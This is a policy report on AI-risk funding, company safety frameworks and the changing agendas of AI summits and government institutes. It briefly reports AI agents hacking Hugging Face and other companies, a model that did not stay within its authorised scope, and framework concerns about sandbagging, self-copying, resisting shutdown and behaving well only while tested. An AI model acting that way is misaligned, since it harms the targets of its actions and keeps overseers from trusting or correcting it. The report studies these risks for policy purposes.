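The founders first made their 80% promise well before the listing. It covers future giving, so they could still change their minds, and its value will change with the share price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic will add three shares for every share that longer-serving employees donate, and one for every share from newer staff. Some employees will give through donor-advised funds, accounts where money can stay for years before it reaches a working charity.

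The Public Benefit Fund can also delay its spending. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, or $4 billion on $80 billion. But Anthropic plans to make the fund a limited liability company that it owns outright, and the payout rule doesn't apply to such companies. Anthropic says this structure lets it pay particular groups of people directly as well as give to nonprofits. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

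Anthropic's board can choose to add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by half, starting at about $124.50 a share.

Nobody has said how much of this money will go to AI risks. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism will benefit, but effective altruists also support global health and animal welfare. Charities that send cash to poor households or study wild animals are preparing for the same donors. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if OpenAI also lists its shares.

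### Which risks the money reaches

The table sorts the main donors' money into the five groups of risk. "Some" means at least part of the money goes to that group, "unclear" means the published figures don't allow a classification, and a dash means no listed grant or programme fits.

| Donor | Latest figure | Misuse | Accidents and loss of control | Power concentration | Labour disruption | Everyday harms |
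|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | Over $1bn expected in 2026 | Some | Probably most | Unclear | Some | Unclear |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Over $150m so far in 2026 | Some | – | – | – | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34m in 2025 | Some | Some | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Safety Fund, latest grants | Over $5m | 6 of 11 projects | 3 of 11 projects | – | – | – |
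| Anthropic, research on work | $200m | – | – | – | All | – |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn, including health | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Humanity AI | $500m over five years | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Some | Some |

The gaps exist mainly because donors such as Coefficient Giving report their funding by type of work rather than by risk. A programme that trains researchers, for example, may send one of them to study bioweapons and another to study deceptive models. Biosecurity funding is also hard to classify, because better masks and faster vaccines protect people from any pandemic, whether or not AI helped to cause it.

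Accidents and loss of control probably receive the most philanthropic money, because Coefficient Giving's largest grant is for alignment research, as is much of its other work. Calculating the exact share would require reading and classifying each grant.

Power concentration has the least identifiable funding. In 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one $4 million grant round for it, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026. Some technical safety grants may also help reduce this risk.

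### Who pays for work on jobs and everyday harms

Until recently, labour disruption received very little money from AI companies. When Anthropic started a programme of economic research in June 2025, it planned 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*), for a total of at most $2.5 million. The later commitment of $200 million is 80 times as large, although it covers ways of dealing with the economic effects as well as research.

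Labour economists have long studied automation. Universities pay many of their salaries and government statistical agencies collect much of their data, but hardly anyone counts those costs as AI safety funding, so the subject looks more neglected in a list of AI safety grants than it is. Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch will add some specialised work, because Epoch is starting new programmes on the economics of AI.

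Anthropic could become one of the most important funders of research into job losses that its own products may cause. Economists might hesitate to publish results that would embarrass the company, or might choose questions likely to interest it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it wanted to fund people with varied political views, which would help with political bias but wouldn't make the researchers independent of the company.

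Different donors fund work on everyday harms. General foundations such as Ford support the civil-rights and digital-rights groups that do much of the work on biased software and surveillance. Their grants are usually much smaller than those for technical safety. Ford's 2023 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was worth about $440,000 a year. The new grant to Redwood is worth at least $35 million a year, roughly 80 times as much.

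These are single grants to very different organisations, so the ratio doesn't describe the two fields as a whole. Redwood needs expensive computing power and competes with AI companies for staff, while a campaign group can achieve a lot with a few lawyers and organisers. Still, a grant of Redwood's size would transform almost any civil-rights group that works on AI.

Misuse depends less on philanthropy than the other risks do, because governments already pay for cyberdefence and preparation against biological attacks.

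### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Much of the money for checking AI companies comes from people who became rich by founding or investing in them. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". For example, OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Redwood relies for funding on Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

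This could cause two problems. One is that funding might collapse when AI share prices do. At 850 million shares, the Public Benefit Fund would lose about $1 billion for every $1.20 fall in Anthropic's share price. That is as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Effective altruists already lost a major donor in this way in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. He later went to prison for fraud.

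The other problem is that a group hoping for money from Anthropic's staff has a reason to criticise Anthropic gently, even if nobody asks it to. The seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company will also own the Public Benefit Fund, so anyone who wanted the fund to pay for research on the power of AI companies would be asking one of those companies for the money.

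Some corporate giving also helps to spread the donor's product. Anthropic's Claude Corps programme pays fellows to work at nonprofits, and Fortune (2026) reports that at least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free Claude credits. The economists in the 2025 programme were also to get free access to Anthropic's products.

Defenders of the donors have some good replies. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't personally profit from it. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal-welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Berger expects Coefficient Giving to grow but doesn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

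The link to share prices may help if AI advances faster than investors expect, because the danger and the donors' wealth could then rise together, making money available when it is most needed. But if AI shares crashed, safety groups could lose their funding while existing models remained in use, and the crash wouldn't necessarily make those models any safer.

Having more donors would do more to widen the range of risks that get funded than to keep funding stable. A thousand Anthropic employees might fund work on a wider range of risks than one foundation does, but their shares would all lose value on the same day. They may also turn to the same few advisers. Shorb thinks relationships with those advisers could matter more to charities than contact with the employees.

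New donors will also need people to find and check projects, and Coefficient Giving already says it lacks staff rather than money. It has responded partly by reducing checks on grants, so a typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster approval helps new projects, but having fewer checks gives each grantmaker's opinion more weight.

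### How totals get inflated

The size of the field's budget became a political issue after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused groups linked to effective altruism of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Critics who think a few donors have manufactured concern about AI have a reason to look for a large budget.

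In October, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who writes the newsletter AI Panic, published a map of the field's funding, which she put at $2.9 billion. In an earlier post, she had put the total at half a billion dollars.

Maps like this can count the same money more than once, because many organisations pass on part of what they receive. Suppose a donor gives $100 million to a fund, the fund gives $80 million of it to a training programme, and the programme gives $20 million of that to research groups. The recipients' incomes add up to $200 million, although only $100 million entered the field.

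Weiss-Blatt's list includes a post about a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute. The institute later gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million to study how AI affects nuclear, biological and cyber risks, according to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). If the grant came out of the donation, a funding map that adds both amounts counts the $1.5 million twice.

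Double counting can't fully explain the increase from half a billion dollars to $2.9 billion. Coefficient Giving's AI safety figures for 2024 to 2026 add up to more than $1.5 billion, if it meets its 2026 target. A total of $2 billion to $3 billion over many years is therefore plausible, but $2.9 billion is far above any published estimate of the annual budget. A sound total would count only money from original donors, state the years it covers, and separate promises from payments.

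Even an accurate total couldn't show that the risks are imaginary, since people can pay to publicise a real danger. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, concedes that many organisations warning about AI have plenty of money and deserve scepticism. But he argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on these organisations, and have their own interests in keeping AI unregulated. A fair account of who funds the debate would count both sides' money by the same rules.

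### Why China has almost no independent safety money

Independent AI safety groups in China have "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk. The country has 539 billionaires worth $2.2 trillion, so one or two interested donors could support a whole field. Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023, 27 times the $21 billion given in China. A shortage of rich people can't explain a gap that large, because American billionaires have about four times as much wealth as Chinese billionaires.

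ChinaTalk blames the shortage of Chinese charitable funding for AI safety more on the law than on a lack of concern about AI. China's 2016 Charity Law requires charities to work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly choose causes that the state approves of, such as health and education. Companies provide 77% of donations, whereas in the United States individuals provide 67%. A second law from 2016 requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and public-security authorities supervise them. Many Chinese nonprofits that once got 80% to 90% of their money from abroad now get about that share from inside the country.

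New money from Anthropic's staff or Coefficient Giving therefore can't easily fill the gap. Some Chinese companies try to profit from safety by selling it as a service. Most other safety work takes place in state-backed institutions, where it competes with other goals. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has a dedicated safety programme and produces about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety, but it also builds its own AI models. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes began in 2025 as a network of people who already had jobs elsewhere, without its own budget or staff.

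The source of funding affects both how many Chinese researchers work on AI safety and which risks they can study. A young American can join a small nonprofit and spend years on a danger that neither the government nor any AI company takes seriously yet. In China, someone who wants to do the same usually has to persuade a state institution first. That is probably hardest for research on power concentration, because the researcher would need the state's support to study how a state might misuse AI to strengthen its own control.

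## How AI companies choose which risks to track

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also pay for a lot of work on AI risks, and each decides which risks to work on. They publish some of these choices in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when they appear. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all cover biological and chemical weapons, but none has a category for job losses.

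### How a category leads to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories", one of which is biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold in this category if it meaningfully helps a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what people could get from the tools they had in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine could find then wouldn't count.

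OpenAI's tests follow the five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the weapon's release. For example, they check whether a model can help someone fix a failed laboratory procedure. A group of company leaders studies the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must secure the model against theft and have strong enough safeguards against malicious users before releasing it. The company's top leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

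A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents. OpenAI requires safeguards for these models during development, even if it doesn't plan to release them.

OpenAI's framework requires testing only for risks in its categories, and only the results of those tests can delay a release. If a new model were about to put half the world's translators out of work, the framework wouldn't require OpenAI to find out or to delay the release.

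Tracking a risk category can also lead a company to do more work before a model crosses a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. But it found that reaching the threshold was becoming harder to rule out, and the assessment was more subjective than it liked, so it published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

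### What the four companies track

| Risk | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Meta (version 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Tracked, with nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | No threshold | Tracked | Tracked, including large-scale scams |
| AI research automation | Tracked | One threshold | Two thresholds | Tracked as a route to loss of control |
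| Loss of control | Under research | One threshold | One lower-level threshold | Tracked |
| Manipulation | Removed | No threshold | Exploratory threshold | Scams only, under cyberattack |

OpenAI's column may soon be out of date, because the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

A company can address a risk without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic's own agents hacked other companies in 2026. The policy covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic prioritises most, and the company deals with other concerns through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society.

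OpenAI puts several loss-of-control risks in "research categories" because it doesn't think it understands them well enough to set firm thresholds. These include sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The cyber category provides some protection instead, since OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before it can widely use a model with High cyber capability inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, points out that cyber is the only category that triggers such safeguards.

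Meta added loss of control to the risks it tracks in the second version of its framework. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses on two failures: losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release, and losing the ability to monitor the model afterwards. The first could happen if a model recognises a test and behaves well only until the test ends.

The categories then determine what each model's main safety assessment covers. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives results for the framework's three risk areas and treats the model's broader content safety separately. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the same three areas.

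### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how AI would lead to the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the capability that makes the harm possible.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** the harm could not happen at that scale or cost, or at the hands of those people, with the tools of 2021.
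- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

Meta uses four criteria similar to OpenAI's. It has no separate test of measurability, but its "plausible" criterion requires a scenario that the company can simulate. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier Meta framework influenced its list, so agreement between the two companies is weak evidence that the criteria are right.

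Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind uses its own lists of risks, its staff's expertise and outside research to judge where severe harm is most likely. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the latest version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Anthropic defines catastrophic risks broadly, as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. It promises to explain in regular risk reports how it chooses which to assess.

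A company that tracks only the risks it can measure can end up leaving out a very severe one. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its research categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

Even a risk that a company continues to track can be hard to measure. Anthropic's models would meet its threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would mean two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

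Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. It decided that AI tools don't meet the second test if they only keep progress from slowing. A model could therefore do much of the company's research without meeting that test. Anthropic argues that progress would then probably continue at the same rate rather than accelerate, but concedes that the threshold has been difficult to define.

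### Why jobs and most concentrated power stay out

The table applies OpenAI's criteria to two invented scenarios. The answers are rough judgements, not OpenAI's own.

| Criterion | AI replaces three million workers over ten years | A head of state uses a loyal military AI to stage a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly, because tests show what a model can do but not whom employers will dismiss | Hard, because the danger depends on who controls the model |
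| Severe | Probably | Probably |
| Net new | Disputed, because older machines also replaced workers | Probably, because earlier coups needed willing soldiers |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably not | Possibly |

Labour disruption could be severe enough for AI companies to track. If three million people who each earned $100,000 lost a year's pay, they would lose $300 billion in total. But the losses would build up gradually, and governments could respond with benefits or retraining. Meta explicitly leaves harms to other company processes if they unfold gradually or if people can partly repair them.

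A gradual harm can still become impossible to reverse. Job losses, for example, might become irreversible if workers also lost their political influence. Someone who expects this could argue that labour disruption meets the last criterion, though it would be hard to design a test that detected this outcome in advance.

All four frameworks cover whether AI can do people's jobs, but only jobs in AI research. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant would. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace its whole research staff, and one of Google DeepMind's is a model that could automate the work of any team at Google that tries to improve AI. Meta looks for models that can consistently do tasks typical of an AI researcher's work. The resulting safeguards protect the models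 from theft and keep them under human control, but do nothing for the researchers and engineers whose jobs the models could do.

Power concentration gets slightly more attention. Anthropic mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" in its threshold for automated research. For models that cross this threshold, it recommends controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on use. Such controls would directly address the danger that a few insiders could use AI to seize power. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other companies don't. Anthropic's own plan includes logging all critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees.

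Google DeepMind thinks its ordinary controls, such as background checks and limits on access, are enough to prevent insiders from misusing the dangerous capabilities it tracks. But background checks would do little to stop the company's own leaders if they wanted to use those capabilities to gain power.

AI companies have reasonable grounds for tracking only a short list of risks. OpenAI says it set a high bar for inclusion so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Safeguards inside a model also can't create new jobs for the people it replaces. But a company controls how quickly it releases models and who can use them, and both affect how much time workers and governments have to adapt.

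### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added manipulation

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. It said its framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion didn't fit the criteria. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI still banned the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigated influence operations and supported state laws on labelling AI-generated content.

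Five months later, Google DeepMind added a category for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" when the stakes are high, according to the company's definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) presented the change as part of an effort to stay ahead of emerging risks.

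The companies disagree less about the danger than this suggests. Google DeepMind also thinks that society can defend itself against manipulation and that the harm would develop relatively slowly. It uses these points to argue against very expensive security for models that could manipulate people, whereas OpenAI used a similar point to help justify having no category for manipulation.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm may explain much of the difference. An AI system could change who governs a country by swinging a close election, but it might injure nobody and cause no calculable financial loss, so it would probably fall below OpenAI's threshold. Experts in the Delphi study would probably object to leaving out such cases, since 22% put disinformation and influence among their top three concerns.

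Researchers can measure persuasion, at least in experiments. In a method described by Google DeepMind (2026), they record people's opinions and randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups in which a model steers them, more explicitly in one than in the other. They then measure changes in opinions and behaviour. It is harder to predict from such an experiment whether a model could severely harm a whole country.

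In its April 2026 framework, Google DeepMind still called its manipulation threshold exploratory and warned that it might change substantially. Persuasion is still outside the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which therefore wouldn't require special safeguards for a model just because it was exceptionally good at changing people's minds.

### When competitors do less

A threshold constrains a company only to the extent that the company has committed to act on it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version of the policy narrowed this to a commitment to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, or when its competitors have strong safeguards that it hasn't yet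 matched.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. Under these exceptions, two risks with similar thresholds may get different protection, depending on what competitors do about each one.

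Parts of the frameworks now overlap with legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit those duties.

### What the 2026 incidents moved

OpenAI's cyber category had large effects in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

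The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but didn't define them. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The company was still rewriting it on 18 August, 11 days after its warning about Astra.

By then, the company had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. Many research projects on Astra and cybersecurity were also on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese said staff could not continue their work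 until their training runs met the new requirements. Researchers therefore had a strong reason to spend their time on safeguards.

OpenAI also put more computing power into understanding how its models reason. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. If that overhead applies to a whole training run, one that needed 100,000 hours of chip time would now need 120,000.

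The Hugging Face attack was not the only reason for these changes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and the evidence about Astra, a different model from the one involved. Either might have led to a pause without the other. But the attack showed that models could do serious damage during testing, before release, and OpenAI's later plans address that risk directly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes containing models in isolated environments during research and closely monitoring them when staff use them.

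Concern about loss of control also delayed a product. In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework had no tracked category for that kind of failure, so the company seems to have responded to a risk outside its formal list.

Anthropic says it paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If each engineer costs $300,000 a year, the group costs $45 million a year, more than 11 times the size of the only public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration that 80,000 Hours knew of in 2025. Some of this work isn't about AI risks, since reliability includes keeping an ordinary product running. The engineers came from product development, so their transfer doesn't show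 that one AI risk gained resources at another's expense.

### Research on jobs without a threshold

Companies do some work on labour disruption outside their frameworks, such as the economic research that Anthropic funds. Suppose Anthropic's economists found that its next model could do most of the work of paralegals. The company could publish the result, pay for retraining or release the model more slowly, but its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't require any of these. The policy would call for safeguards if there were evidence that the same model could help a novice make a biological weapon. An economist who wanted to delay the release because of job losses would have to persuade the company's leaders without a written rule to cite.

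## How summits and government institutes changed their priorities

Governments' summit declarations and the mandates of their AI institutes show which risks they thought worth naming. The joint declaration from the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, contained the word "risk" 18 times. The Paris statement of 2025 contained it once, and the New Delhi declaration of 2026 didn't contain it at all. In the same period, Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their institutes.

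### What the four declarations name

The table compares the texts that governments endorsed at the four summits. The Seoul column combines a leaders' declaration, its annex and a longer statement by ministers.

| Group of risk | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Central: cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Central: chemical and biological weapons | Brief: "information integrity" | Only "potential security aspects" |
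| Accidents and loss of control | Central: control and alignment | Central: AI that evades human oversight | Only general references to safety | Only a call for "robust" AI |
| Power concentration | Not named | Not named | Brief: market concentration | Not named as a risk |
| Labour disruption | Not named | Brief: retraining | Prominent: effects on jobs | Prominent, but as skills and retraining |
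| Everyday harms | Listed: bias, privacy | Brief: privacy, environment | Prominent: energy and environment | Prominent, but only energy and resources |

The UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called bias, privacy and fairness "critically important", but covered them in one paragraph. It then discussed the most advanced models, which it said could cause catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional".

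The ministers at Seoul went into more detail about loss of control. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they were concerned about models that might get round safeguards, deceive people or copy themselves without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds for severe risks and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

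The Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds. Its one short paragraph on trust and safety praises the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The statement gives more space to jobs and AI's energy use. It calls for a network of observatories to study jobs, and says this was the first summit to discuss energy use.

In New Delhi, governments organised their declaration around seven pillars, including access to AI, science, skills and energy efficiency. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

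The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention weapons, but it includes only what delegates were willing to sign. Several governments that endorsed it were still testing how much models could help people make weapons, so the omission doesn't mean they had lost interest in the issue.

### Hosts, guests and timing

The host strongly influenced each summit's subject. Rishi Sunak hosted the first summit and co-chaired the leaders' session at the second, according to *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration* (Yang, 2024). The guest list also hardly changed. *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as having discussed safety testing with AI companies at Bletchley Park. The same eleven signed the Seoul leaders' declaration.

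France invited a much wider group to Paris, with participants from more than 100 countries. It co-chaired the summit with India and chose themes that included public-interest AI and the future of work. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) describes a coalition that France launched there with two United Nations agencies. The coalition had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies. Environmental harm therefore had a ministry's support in addition to its mention in the summit's text.

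The American and British governments refused to sign the statement in Paris (Business Standard, 2025). Britain said it lacked "practical clarity" (Computing, *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*). Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks earlier, and his vice president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" should not decide the future of AI (quoted in McKay, *UK Rebrands AI Safety Institute to Focus on National Security Risks*).

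India then hosted the first of these summits in the Global South. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, presented the result alongside a "$200 billion boost". A country that hopes to attract investment and spread AI to hundreds of millions of people has good reason to emphasise access. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) interprets the summit as India's attempt to become a counterweight to the United States and China.

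The size of the group may also have made the New Delhi text vaguer. The embassy's list has 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Khaleej Times counted 86 shortly after the summit, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists 91 countries and organisations. But the United States and China had both endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which was quite specific about dangerous models, so disagreement between them can't be the whole explanation.

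Trump's return to office is also only part of the explanation. It probably sped up a change that was already under way, since leaders at the Seoul summit had made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety eight months before he took office. The host, the guests and the American government all changed between the Seoul and Paris summits, so their effects are hard to separate.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

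The British institute began with a broad mandate. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) named four areas for its first tests: misuse, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination. The institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe.

The AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million, and the government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute still needed it. By early 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to one of its progress reports. It had also hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to direct its research on societal impacts. The institute's website later listed a budget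 of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government said it made the change to protect citizens and to build enough public confidence in AI for businesses to adopt it.

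Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". His statement to Parliament, published by Parallel Parliament (2025), said security risks had always been the team's priorities. This was only partly true. Weapons and cyberattacks had been priorities from the start, but so had bias, which the 2023 mandate named.

In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. Seventeen months later, in July 2026, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and divided its work among others. Dunlop criticised the decision in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, warning that three departments would now have to work out their roles, which could make it unclear who is responsible for what. Work on bias, which was already scattered across programmes, could easily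 suffer as a result.

The AI Security Institute moved closer to the prime minister. According to the UK Government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, it now belongs to the same central office as a new AI Taskforce, set up to promote growth and the use of AI in public services. The move could help the institute's warnings reach the prime minister sooner. It could also make unwelcome findings more awkward, because the taskforce in the same office is trying to get AI adopted.

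The institute continued to research loss of control after it was renamed, though the phrase did not appear in the press release about the new name. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked what the government was doing about AI that might evade human control. The minister cited the institute's tests and the many vulnerabilities they had found, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a few organisations to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

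But testing models before release doesn't cover every harm. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour politician Anneliese Dodds complains that the institute's tests did not stop Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. The institute has no power to block a release, so its tests might not have prevented the problem even if they had predicted it.

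### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week as the Bletchley summit. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* explains that the government placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, following President Biden's executive order on AI. The White House wanted it to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and write guidance on algorithmic discrimination, privacy and labels for AI-generated content. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, far less than the British institute received.

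In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that the centre would help American companies innovate. Its new mandate covered "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

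| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate in 2023 | Misuse, societal impacts, system security, loss of control | Tests for dangerous capabilities; guidance on discrimination, privacy and AI-generated content |
| Mandate after renaming | Security and crime, without a focus on bias or free speech | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign AI; support for American industry |
| Official reason | Protect citizens and build confidence in AI | End what Lutnick called censorship and regulation |
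| Published resources | £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff | Up to $10 million in 2024 |
| Main change in research | Less on bias, more on crime | Less on discrimination, more on foreign models |

The American research agenda probably changed more than the British one, although both countries kept testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. In 2025 the American centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for security flaws and for repeating the Chinese government's version of events. The second test measures bias, but of a very different kind from that of a mortgage program that discriminates against applicants of colour.

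The US government, too, kept some work on loss of control. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, assigned the centre a role in research on how to understand and control AI systems. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks.

### Public money for alignment research

Shortly after Britain renamed it, the AI Security Institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside researchers. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, named alignment and human oversight as "2 of the key open questions in technical AI safety", according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The choice of these questions suggests that the institute had not given up on loss of control.

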